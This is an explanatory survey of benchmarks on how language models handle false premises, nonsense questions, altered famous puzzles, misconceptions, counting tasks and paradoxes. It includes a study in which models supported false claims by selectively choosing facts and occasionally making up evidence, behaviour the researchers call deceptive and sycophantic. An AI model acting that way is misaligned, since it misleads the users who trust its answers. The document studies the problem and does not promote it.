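Sathyanathan and colleagues tested six models in late 2025, each with reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum. Comparing each model with itself isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing different models. Overall accuracy rose with reasoning for all six, most for GPT-OSS 20B (from 54.2% to 65.7%) and least for Qwen 3 32B (from 68.9% to 70.9%).

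Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. At the highest level of presupposition, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. These figures include neutral responses, so the models endorsed false claims less often than the figures suggest.

The overall gains also came from different changes in each model. Qwen 3 8B challenged 67.2% of false claims with reasoning, up from 54.7%, but agreed with only 69.8% of true claims, down from 76.8%. Much of its apparent improvement on false claims could therefore come from disagreeing more often in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved mainly on true claims, from 70.4% to 82.8%, while its accuracy on false claims rose only slightly, from 71.6% to 73.2%. Its accuracy on mixed claims, where the right response is neutral, fell from 18.5% to 5.0% because it took a side more often with reasoning.

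Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, along with the reasoning the model wrote before each response. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of cases. In 82% of those uncertain cases, or about 47% of the total, the model then made small mistakes while assembling evidence for the claim, and later steps built on them. In 43% of cases, the model selected supporting facts, omitted contrary ones or misrepresented what was known. It made up evidence in about 12% of cases, almost always at the two levels where the user had asked for a piece of writing.

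The percentages cover only wrong answers. The reasoning behind correct answers might express uncertainty just as often, so nobody can tell from this analysis whether an answer is more likely to be wrong when its reasoning expresses uncertainty.

Sathyanathan and colleagues describe the selective use of facts as deceptive and connect it with sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Some of it may have a simpler explanation in the prompts. Half of the 240 responses came from the two writing levels, where the user had asked for a text supporting the claim, and writing such a text involves choosing favorable facts. A model that complies has still produced misinformation, but it may have been following an instruction rather than accepting a false premise.

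### Questions that make no sense

BullshitBench gives a more favorable picture of the best models. Its creator, Peter Gostev, wrote questions that use real technical vocabulary but make no sense. One treats "fiduciary intensity" as a measurable property of a paragraph in a board resolution. The current version, *BullshitBench v2*, which Gostev publishes under the name petergpt, has 100 questions: 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics.

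Three judge models grade every response as "clear pushback" if the tested model rejects the premise, "partial challenge" if it raises problems but still works with the premise, or "accepted nonsense" if it treats the question as valid.

In 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly pushed back on 91% of the questions, and Claude models took the top 11 places. The best model from another developer, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, reached 78%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 reached 67%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48%, and some models reached only 2%.

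Progress has been uneven. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43%, less than half of Sonnet 4.6's score, while Google's score fell from 48% with Gemini 3 Pro to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. By May 2026, Gostev's own page covered 156 combinations. The latest addition, a chat version of GPT-5.5, clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

More reasoning did not reliably help, and it lowered the scores of several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they spend the extra effort constructing an answer instead of checking whether the question should be answered.

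### Why the tests disagree

Results differ widely between tests, even for a single model. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on about 60% of Jung and Gonen's questions about the meaning of invented terms. With reasoning on, it challenged 74% of the false claims that Sathyanathan and colleagues used. Arena reports a score of 20% for it on BullshitBench.

The results depend largely on grading. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique of the benchmark, cites Gemini 2.0 Flash's response to the question about fiduciary intensity. The model wrote that this was not a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the response the lowest grade.

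Jung and Gonen's judge might well have counted the same response as abstaining, because its instructions were to accept answers that express enough uncertainty or point out a problem with the question, even if the model then offers something else. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstaining responses by hand and found false or invented information in 11 of them (17%). In one, Mistral 7B wrote that the invented "Delta Air train crash" was not widely known, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport that never happened.

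GPT-5.5's score depends heavily on the standard, rising from 34% if only clear pushback counts to 73% if partial challenges count too.

The critique argues that BullshitBench confuses noticing a flaw with refusing to continue. A keyword search found phrases such as "not a real concept" in 194 of the 3,242 responses with the lowest grade, or 6%. The true share could be higher, since the same phrases appeared in only a third of the responses that clearly pushed back. But giving those 194 responses the middle grade would hardly have changed the gap between developers. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average for DeepSeek's models would have risen from 0.43 to 0.48, and for Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36.

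Gostev's standard is reasonable for a test of what users end up believing. Someone who receives a scoring system for fiduciary intensity may well use it, despite the brief warning at the start. But some of the project's charts wrongly call the result a "detection rate", since a model can detect a problem and still fail the test. Ashita Orbis proposes grading detection separately.

Grading may also explain part of the effect of reasoning. Ashita Orbis compared 25 models at different reasoning settings and found that reasoning helped 8, hurt 11 and made no clear difference to 6. Reasoning tended to make Claude's responses shorter and other models' responses longer, and longer responses are more likely to obscure an objection with an answer. However, the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was only −0.38, so changes in length account for about 14% of the variation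 in score changes.

Neither Jung and Gonen nor Sathyanathan and colleagues tested any Claude models, which lead on BullshitBench, so their results do not show how the best models on that benchmark would handle invented names or false claims. Anthropic's own tests suggest that Claude models have room for improvement. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's published results, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false premises 76% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 80%, on a version of the test that Anthropic had made harder.

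Web search would probably help more with invented names than with nonsense questions. A search for an invented festival finds nothing, which suggests that the festival doesn't exist. But the terms in a BullshitBench question are real and only their combination is meaningless, so a search for them finds plenty of pages.

### The cost of abstaining too often

All 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score. Such a model would also get a perfect score in PhantomBench's main results, which is why Jung and Gonen also measured how often models abstain on common, real things. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most on invented things but also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their success may come from a general tendency to abstain.

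The downside of abstaining more often depends on how many questions are faulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions concern things that do not exist. A cautious model abstains on 90% of those and 20% of the rest, so it invents 5 answers and withholds 190 that the user should have had. A less cautious model abstains on 70% of the faulty questions and 2% of the rest, so it invents 15 answers and withholds 19. The cautious model therefore invents 10 fewer answers but leaves 171 more valid questions unanswered. That might be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but probably not for questions about film festivals.

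A model is not always wrong to abstain from a question about something real. Jung and Gonen asked where and when questions about every term, including general scientific terms that have no particular place or date. A model that declines to say where such a term was discovered has correctly rejected a false presupposition. The abstention rates for common things therefore somewhat overstate the problem.

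A better test would pair each faulty question with a sensible one in almost the same words, and give credit only when the model rejects the first and answers the second.

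## Controlled tests: the pull of popular information

Researchers also study popularity bias mainly with pairs of nearly identical questions. Models know famous facts better than obscure ones and tend towards famous answers. They may also repeat a false claim because many people believe it.

These three errors need different remedies. A model that gets an obscure poet's birthplace wrong lacks a fact that a web search could supply. When a model solves the wrong puzzle, the question already contains all the information it needs. If a model repeats a misconception, a search may turn up more pages with the same mistake.

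### Famous and obscure facts

Researchers need a measure of fame to test whether models know more about famous things. For PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, Mallen and colleagues used monthly visits to the Wikipedia page of the person or thing in the question. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) instead counted documents in models' training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted those that mention both Dante and Florence.

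A document that mentions both Dante and his birthplace may not say that he was born there. When Kandpal and colleagues checked one document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Page views have a different weakness, because they measure the fame of the subject rather than of the fact. Dante is famous, but few people could name his grandchildren. This difference matters for predicting errors. When the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the total number of documents that mentioned either one no longer helped to predict accuracy.

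The joint count predicted accuracy well. The largest version of BLOOM, a family of models with public training data, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents linked the subject to the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

Questions about obscure facts might just be harder. To check, Kandpal and colleagues measured human accuracy on similar questions and found it was highest on those with the fewest relevant documents. But the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the result shows that the answers were easy to look up, not that they were easy to remember. Obscure facts may also be badly documented. If the few available sources disagree, or several people share a name, the reference answer may be wrong.

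Stronger evidence comes from changing the training data. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after deleting every document that linked the subject of a sampled question to its answer. Accuracy fell sharply on questions for which many documents were deleted but changed little where few were, since the original model rarely answered those questions correctly. However, the deletions removed about 30% of the training text, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Training a third model with a similar amount of unrelated text removed would have shown how much of the drop came from training on less text.

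Larger models did better on obscure facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that, if only size changed, a model might need a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM, to do well on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They also doubted that more web text would help much, because five large text collections had mostly the same common facts and the same rare ones.

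Retrieval, which means finding relevant text and adding it to the prompt, was more promising. On PopQA it helped most with questions about obscure subjects, which even large models answered poorly from memory. But for about a tenth of the questions, GPT-3 was right from memory and wrong after reading the retrieved text. Mallen and colleagues got better results by using retrieval only for questions about obscure subjects.

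*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test built from the riddles of many communities, reports that web search lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 11.8 percentage points. This may be because search reinforces associations with familiar keywords. Asked in a Swahili riddle from Kenya for the home of the Lunatic Express, a nickname for the Uganda Railway, several models answered with the railway itself.

Other evidence from recent models is mixed. Jung and Gonen found that models abstain on rare terms and names in much the same pattern as on invented ones, which suggests that obscure facts remain a problem. But in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), which tests models on cases from published research, the number of citations had no significant effect on accuracy. This is weaker evidence against a popularity effect than it seems, because citations reflect how well scholars know a finding, not how often it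 appears in training text, and the cases required causal reasoning as well as recall.

### Famous puzzles with a changed detail

The altered cowboy riddle belongs to a larger group of tests that change a detail in a famous puzzle. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024) collects dozens of examples, including a trolley problem in which the five people on the track are already dead. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test built from 158 pairs of mostly elementary problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) simplifies 97 famous puzzles into "unpuzzles", whose answers should be obvious. The egg riddle below is one of the 30 pairs that Fascendini and colleagues used.

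| Puzzle | Familiar version | Altered version | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | A trolley will hit five people unless you divert it towards one. Do you? | The five people are already dead. | Philosophers disagree; no |
| Two cars | Two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. When do they meet? | They drive away from each other. | After about 2.3 hours; never |
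| Chameleons | An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both take on the third color. Can they all become the same color? | There are 15 purple ones. | No; yes |
| Eggs | Six people each take one of six eggs. How can one egg still be in the basket? | Five people each take one. | The last person took the basket too; nobody took the sixth egg |

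A two-character edit makes the chameleon puzzle easy. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colors by either 0 or 3. For every chameleon to end up the same color, the other two colors must both reach zero, which is possible only if their numbers differ by a multiple of 3 at the start. No two of the original numbers, 13, 15 and 17, differ by a multiple of 3. In the altered version, there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so they can pair off and all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes" to this version, but it worked through the argument about multiples of 3 and never mentioned pairing.

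The table shows accuracy on both versions for some of the models in three of these tests. The models in the riddle test answered without extended reasoning.

| Test | Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoR-Bench | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 |
| RoR-Bench | o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 |
| Unpuzzles | DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 |
| Unpuzzles | o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| Unpuzzles | o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |
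| Riddles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Riddles | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Riddles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o1 did almost equally well on the original questions in Unpuzzles and RoR-Bench, but they got at least twice as many altered questions right on Unpuzzles. In RoR-Bench, 32 of the altered problems have no solution, but this explains little of the gap. Even if DeepSeek-R1 got all 32 wrong, its accuracy on the other 126 was only about 28%. Yan and colleagues also required each altered problem to need a completely different method, and they chose originals that leading models could already solve, which widens the gap between original and altered scores. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on how the designers choose and edit the puzzles.

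The question about the cars also falsely assumes that they will meet. A model that answers "2.3 hours" may be repeating a familiar solution, accepting the false assumption, or both, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

Extended reasoning had mixed effects in 2025. On RoR-Bench, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the original problems from 77.3% to 80.0% but lowered its score on the altered ones from 26.8% to 25.1%. On Unpuzzles, the reasoning models generally did better than the others.

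Reasoning looks more useful in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), which tested eight models with and without reasoning on 20 counterintuitive probability problems and 50 textbook exercises. Average accuracy was 59% on the counterintuitive problems and 96% on the exercises. All the models except Mistral Large 3 did better with reasoning, and the gains were larger on the counterintuitive problems. The best score on those was 84%, from GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

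One of the 20 problems reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three. In the version by Avena and colleagues, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host cannot tell apart from the other. The host opens an unpicked door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two. The door reveals the sheep the contestant doesn't want.

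If the contestant picked the special sheep (probability 1/3), the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car (also 1/3), the host would have revealed the ordinary sheep only half the time. The contestant is therefore twice as likely to have picked the special sheep as the car (1/3 against 1/6) and should stay, but several models recommended switching.

### Separating familiarity from difficulty

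The two versions in a matched pair have the same topic, length and most of the same wording, but changing the answer also changes the problem. A model could do worse on the altered version because the famous answer misleads it or because the new problem is harder for it.

Malek and colleagues addressed this with a third version, in which they moved 64 of the simplified puzzles to new settings and kept the logic the same. For example, the chameleons became fans of three football clubs, and when fans of two different clubs meet, they switch to the third. A model that found the simplified problem too hard should also fail the football version.

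| Version | Average accuracy of nine models |
|---|---|
| Famous puzzle | 68% |
| Simplified puzzle in nearly the same words | 52% |
| Simplified puzzle in a new setting | 62% |

All nine models did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points, so the famous wording caused some of the errors. But the new setting eliminated only about a fifth of them, which on its own would suggest that most had another cause.

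The models' solutions, however, do suggest a pull from the original puzzles. Malek and colleagues read the solutions to all 97 simplified puzzles and looked for assumptions or steps that belonged to the originals. They found them in 32 of o1's 39 wrong solutions and 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36. Models may have recognized some puzzles even in their new settings, which would reconcile the two results. In Avena and colleagues' tests, stronger models sometimes named the source of a disguised problem. If so, a new setting removes only part of the pull, and the comparison underestimates it.

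Fascendini and colleagues tested people to check the riddles' difficulty. A hundred adults got 50.5% of the original riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones, the reverse of the models' pattern, so the altered riddles are not harder in general. The comparison is less fair as a test of flexibility because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, and someone who has heard the egg riddle many times might also blurt out the wrong answer. cpldcpu compares the models' errors to the Einstellung effect, in which people apply a practiced routine to a problem it no longer fits.

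Another part of the same study provides the most direct evidence that memory plays a role. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Difficulty alone would not easily explain these opposite results.

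A model that has memorized a riddle can still solve an altered version of it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, but Gemini solved 86% of the altered versions and Claude only 35%.

Familiar wording also helps models when the usual answer is still correct. Avena and colleagues compared well-known paradoxes with disguised versions that mostly kept the same probabilities. Accuracy was nearly perfect on most of the famous versions and fell by more than 20% on average when the wording changed. High scores on famous puzzles therefore overstate how well models can reason about similar ones.

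All these comparisons require the altered question to have a clear answer, and some of the questions don't have one. In one of cpldcpu's prompts, a barber shaves all the men in town who visit him, and the question is whether he shaves himself. The change removes the paradox but leaves the answer open, because it is unclear whether a barber visits himself. One of the altered riddles asks when Christmas ends. The answer key gives December 25, but by a traditional count Christmas lasts twelve days.

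To limit this problem, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote a puzzle whenever a model gave an unintended but valid answer. Fascendini and colleagues found after collecting their data that some riddles had more than one good answer, so they scored the responses both with and without accepting the alternatives. The gap between original and altered riddles remained in both cases.

### Widespread misconceptions

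A model can also give a popular answer that was never correct. TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, the kind of result that the Inverse Scaling Prize looked for a year later. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words so that the questions asked about ordinary facts, larger models did better than smaller ones. This suggests that the misconceptions, not the format of the questions, made larger models less truthful.

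The 58% figure is probably higher than the rate at which GPT-3 repeated misconceptions in general, because Lin and colleagues wrote many of the questions to target GPT-3 and discarded most of those it consistently got right.

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored about 60% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, far above GPT-3.5's score. Before training on human feedback, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, so more pre-training alone had not solved the problem. The multiple-choice score is not comparable with the 58%, which was for answers in the models' own words. Scores for newer models are also hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been online for years.

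One case in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* shows how a common belief can compete with a well-known fact. It draws on an experiment in which daycare centers began fining parents who collected their children late. Most people would expect fines to reduce lateness, but more parents came late. Models got the case right only 39% of the time, even though the experiment is one of the most cited in behavioral economics. Across the whole test, written reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17, but only by about 5 when the true result was counterintuitive.

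A false answer can mislead a model without being common. Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to their counterintuitive problems and presented it as the user's opinion. When the answer was a typical human mistake, accuracy fell by 11% relative to the original score, or by 7% if they also gave a faulty argument for it. When they used a wrong answer and explanation from another model, accuracy fell by 34%. The models' explanations may have been more convincing, but popularity was clearly not the main factor.

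### When the common answer is the best guess

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that the models are behaving rationally, since almost every riddle on the internet has a trick answer and a model that gives one will usually be right. They reply that it makes no difference whether this is called rational inference or pattern matching, because the models still fail to check whether the question calls for a trick. This describes the error correctly, but whether the habit does much harm depends on how often users ask altered questions.

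In their tests, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 97.7% of the original riddles and 34.6% of the altered ones, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 74.8% and 57.4%. Opus would therefore get more riddles right overall as long as fewer than half of them were altered. In ordinary use the share is probably far lower, so Opus's errors on altered riddles would rarely show. But a model can do well on both kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 96.0% of the original riddles and 86.0% of the altered ones, so Opus would get more right overall only if fewer than about 3% were altered, and then by less than two percentage points.

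The common answer can also be right when the user has made a mistake. Someone who writes that two cars are driving apart and asks when they will meet may well have mistyped a school exercise. Yan and colleagues tested whether models were correcting supposed typos by telling them that the problems contained no errors and that they should follow the literal wording. Accuracy on the altered problems rose by about five points on average, and from 29.9% to 41.0% for o1, so such corrections may explain some of the errors, but not most of them. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for example by refusing to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

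Relying on the common case makes the most sense when the question leaves out the detail that would settle it. If someone asks only whether to walk or drive to a place around the corner, "walk" is a good answer. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions in which the car has to be at the destination, such as a car wash, and models averaged only 40% on this type. The usual advice fails on these questions because they already contain the reason to drive. If a typing mistake is plausible, as with the two cars, a model can answer the question as written and then mention the more familiar version.

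## Controlled tests: counting and logical paradoxes

Counting questions and logical paradoxes require almost no outside knowledge, so missing facts explain few of the errors models make on them.

### Kinds of counting

Counting tasks can require quite different abilities. To count the letters in a word, a model needs information about how the word's tokens are spelled. To count the items in a list, it has to keep a total. Counting the words in a text has elements of both, since the number of tokens is a poor guide to the number of words. A common word is often one token, but a rare one takes several.

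In a combinatorial problem, the things to count are not in the text. For example, the letters of "banana" have 6!/(3! × 2!) = 60 different arrangements, which can be calculated without listing them. Someone who forgets that the two n's are interchangeable gets 120, which is a mistake in reasoning rather than in keeping a total. The experiments below deal with letters and lists, so a model that does badly on them may still be good at combinatorics.

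### How tokens hide letters

GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry" (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024, *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*). The model receives three numbers that identify these tokens but contain no information about their spelling. To count the r's, it must have learned from other text that "st" contains none, "raw" one and "berry" two, and it must then add these counts. If it has learned that "berry" contains an r but not that it contains two, it will answer 2.

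Spelling out "strawberry" letter by letter helps a model count the r's because each letter then becomes a separate token. The model can write a running total next to each r and use it at the next step.

Running code also avoids the problem, because programs work with characters: "strawberry".count("r") returns 3 whatever the tokenizer does. The model still has to write a correct program and copy the word accurately. In *StringLLM* (2024), three small models that wrote code to process random strings got 14% to 22% of the tasks right, and further training raised this to between 67% and 74%.

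### Experiments on letters

Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words and marked a word wrong if any count was wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words. Four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63% to 74%.

The models rarely reported letters that were not in the word, so they had some information about spelling. Their main difficulty was with repeated letters. When a letter appeared two or three times, wrong counts were usually too low. Errors correlated more strongly with the number of repeats in a word (0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model) than with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). Common words were no easier than rare ones, which is evidence against popularity bias as an explanation.

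Fu and colleagues also looked at letters that appear exactly twice. Error rates were similar whether the two copies were in the same token or in different tokens, so the researchers concluded that tokenization is not the main problem.

In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) came to the opposite conclusion after changing the tokens. They had GPT-4o mini count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. When nothing separated the letters, the tokenizer merged them into chunks of two to four. Adding quotation marks and commas around the letters gave each one its own token. The table shows the model's accuracy on 1,000 strings per condition.

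| Letters in string | Run together, immediate answer (%) | Run together, written steps (%) | Separated, immediate answer (%) | Separated, written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30.1 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 96.8 |
| 20–30 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 15.8 | 81.6 |
| 30–40 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

On the longer strings, separating the letters and having the model write out its steps helped a lot together, but neither helped much alone. Written steps even made the model worse on these strings when the letters ran together, perhaps because each misread token throws off the running total. The quotation marks and commas that separate the letters also make the string look like a list, so some of the gain may come from the format rather than the tokens.

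The two studies are compatible. Fu and colleagues gave the models every word as tokens, so their test could show which tokenized words are hardest, but not how well the same models would do with separate letters. Tokenization may make letter counting harder in general, while repeated letters determine which words the models get wrong.

The results in *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) fit this account. Across seven models, accuracy on letter counts had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in a word (−0.05). It correlated more strongly with the true count (−0.31) and the length of the word (−0.21). Tokens did matter when models were asked where a letter first appears in a word, with lower accuracy if the letter was part of a long token (−0.23).

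Word length complicates letter-counting tests, because a word that contains the same letter three times has to be fairly long. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes a set of counting questions on which a rule based only on word length would be right 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always giving the most common answer. A model could therefore appear to count letters when it was only judging word length. When the words and letters were chosen more strictly, the length rule did no better than always giving the most common answer.

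Some models barely seem to count. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly across the possible counts.

Leading models now correctly answer how many r's are in "strawberry", but this may not mean that they can count letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from November 2025 in which they answer this question correctly but make mistakes on variants. Adding an extra r to the word, along with a distracting parenthesis, misled Gemini. The paper also presents evidence that developers trained recent models on the original question. The screenshots are hand-picked and give no error rate, but they resemble the results for altered riddles.

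### Lists and long runs

Tokenization does not seem to be the main cause of list-counting errors. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, all seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the random strings took about four times as many tokens per item on the longest lists. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may hide some harm from the extra tokens. But the number of tokens would not explain why, in one comparison, one Qwen model counted all the ten-item lists correctly but only 5% of the eleven-item lists.

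Newer models handle most short lists correctly. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on lists of up to 20 items and found accuracy of 78% with 2 billion parameters, 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested how many identical items, such as a's separated by commas, 205 models could count without running code. The strings of items grew longer until a model could no longer give the exact number most of the time. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 and Claude Fable 5 reached 317.

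Accuracy stayed close to 100% up to the limit, then collapsed, typically falling from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth the size of the limit. Some errors followed a pattern. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. The limit also depended on the separator between items. One leading model could count to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs (§).

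Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in the limit was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains when models wrote out their steps.

The difference probably arises because the strings are long and repetitive. Written steps help only if a model can keep its place. If it has just written "212" in the middle of a long run of a's, nothing in the text shows which a is the 213th. Dai and Fan asked two models only to copy such a string, and both began to make mistakes after a few hundred items.

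By 2026, the best models could count a list of eleven things, but they still lost count in long runs of identical items when they could not use code. People rarely need models to count such runs, but Dai and Fan suspect that the limit also matters in long tasks where a model has to keep track of something it never writes down. Among 24 models, the counting limit correlated with the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the research group METR, even after adjusting for general ability (0.74). Dai and Fan note that this does not show that long tasks require counting.

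### When a transformer can count exactly

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a row of numbers, called an embedding, and updates these rows through a series of layers. The layers combine information from different positions by taking weighted averages, a step called attention.

An average preserves proportions but not totals. Two-thirds of the letters are a's in both "a a b" and "a a b a a b", so a layer that averages the letters produces the same output for both unless it also has information about position or length.

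With that information, counting can be easy. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). The average embedding for "a a b a c" is (3/5, 1/5, 1/5). Multiplying by the length, 5, gives (3, 1, 1), the exact count of each token. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues prove in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) that a transformer can use this method whenever an embedding has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens.

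With shorter embeddings, the tokens can't each have a number of their own. If each embedding has only two numbers, a and b could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), but c would need something like (0.6, 0.8). Five c's then add 3 to the first number, and a network that reads this number as the count of a's will count three a's when there are none. Real vocabularies contain 100,000 tokens or more, while embeddings usually have a few thousand numbers.

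A transformer can also count a token by giving weight only to the tokens that match it. With c matches, each gets a weight of 1/c, and the network has to turn this back into c. That becomes harder as the count rises, because 1/3 and 1/4 differ by about 0.08, but 1/300 and 1/301 differ by only about 0.00001. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the part of the network that converts 1/c into c must grow in proportion to the length of the text.

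They also trained small transformers to count. As the vocabulary grew beyond the size of the embeddings, accuracy fell until the models did no better than guessing. Larger embeddings and more layers delayed this but did not prevent it.

Zhang and colleagues base their theory on depth instead. Counting one item at a time requires a step for each item, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can update a running total only a fixed number of times before it has to output text. This rules out counting a long list item by item in a single pass, but not the averaging methods.

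These theories explain why exact counting is difficult, but they do not predict where a particular model will fail. Dai and Fan's strings contained only two kinds of token, so the number of distinct tokens cannot easily explain their results. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can do and finds that their predictions conflict, because each describes a different idealized transformer.

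### The barber paradox

A barber lives in a village and shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. Does he shave himself?

Suppose the barber shaves himself. He shaves only villagers who do not shave themselves, so he does not shave himself. Now suppose he does not shave himself. He shaves all the villagers who do not shave themselves, and he is one of them, so he does shave himself. Both assumptions lead to a contradiction.

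In symbols, let S(x, y) mean that x shaves y, and let b be the barber. The description requires that for every villager y:

S(b, y) ↔ ¬S(y, y)

Here ↔ means "exactly when" and ¬ means "not". The barber is a villager, so the rule must hold when y is b. This gives S(b, b) ↔ ¬S(b, b), which is false whether or not he shaves himself. No such barber can exist, and a good answer includes this conclusion.

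The contradiction disappears if the barber shaves only villagers who do not shave themselves, without having to shave all of them. For the barber himself, the rule then becomes S(b, b) → ¬S(b, b), or "if he shaves himself, he does not". This is true as long as he doesn't shave himself, for example because he grows a beard or has a neighbor shave him.

| Whom the barber shaves | Does he shave himself? |
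|---|---|
| All and only the villagers who do not shave themselves | No such barber can exist |
| Only villagers who do not shave themselves, but perhaps not all of them | No |
| All the villagers who do not shave themselves, and perhaps others | Yes |

Moving the barber to another village also removes the contradiction, because the rule no longer applies to him. A model that answers "paradox" to every version is matching the familiar puzzle without checking whether the contradiction still holds.

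### Paradoxes, solvable puzzles and missing premises

Not every question that seems impossible to answer is a paradox. Some self-referential puzzles have exactly one solution, while other questions only lack information.

| Example | Consistent answers | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is false." Is it true? | None | It is a paradox |
| "This sentence is true." Is it true? | Two | Nothing settles it |
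| A says that B is true. B says that C is false. C says that A is false and B is true. Is A true? | One | Yes |
| A vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. How much should the dog get? | One for each possible weight | Ask for the dog's weight |

In the third example, A and B must both be true or both be false. C claims that they differ, so C is false. That makes B true, and therefore A as well. More information would settle the question about the dog, but no information could give the first sentence a consistent answer.

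### Tests of self-reference

*I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) tests self-reference without paradoxes. Each of its 200 items is a sentence about itself with two possible endings, one true and one false. For example, "The number of words in this sentence is" can end in "nine", which is true, or "eight", which is false. A model that leaves the ending out of its count will choose "eight".

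GPT-4 scored in the 60% range, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% to 93% for people. The other models scored close to chance. But the models also did badly when Thrush and colleagues asked about a separate sentence instead of one that referred to itself. Many of the items involve counting words or examining letters, so a wrong answer might come from miscounting rather than from trouble with self-reference. The results are also too old to show how current models would do.

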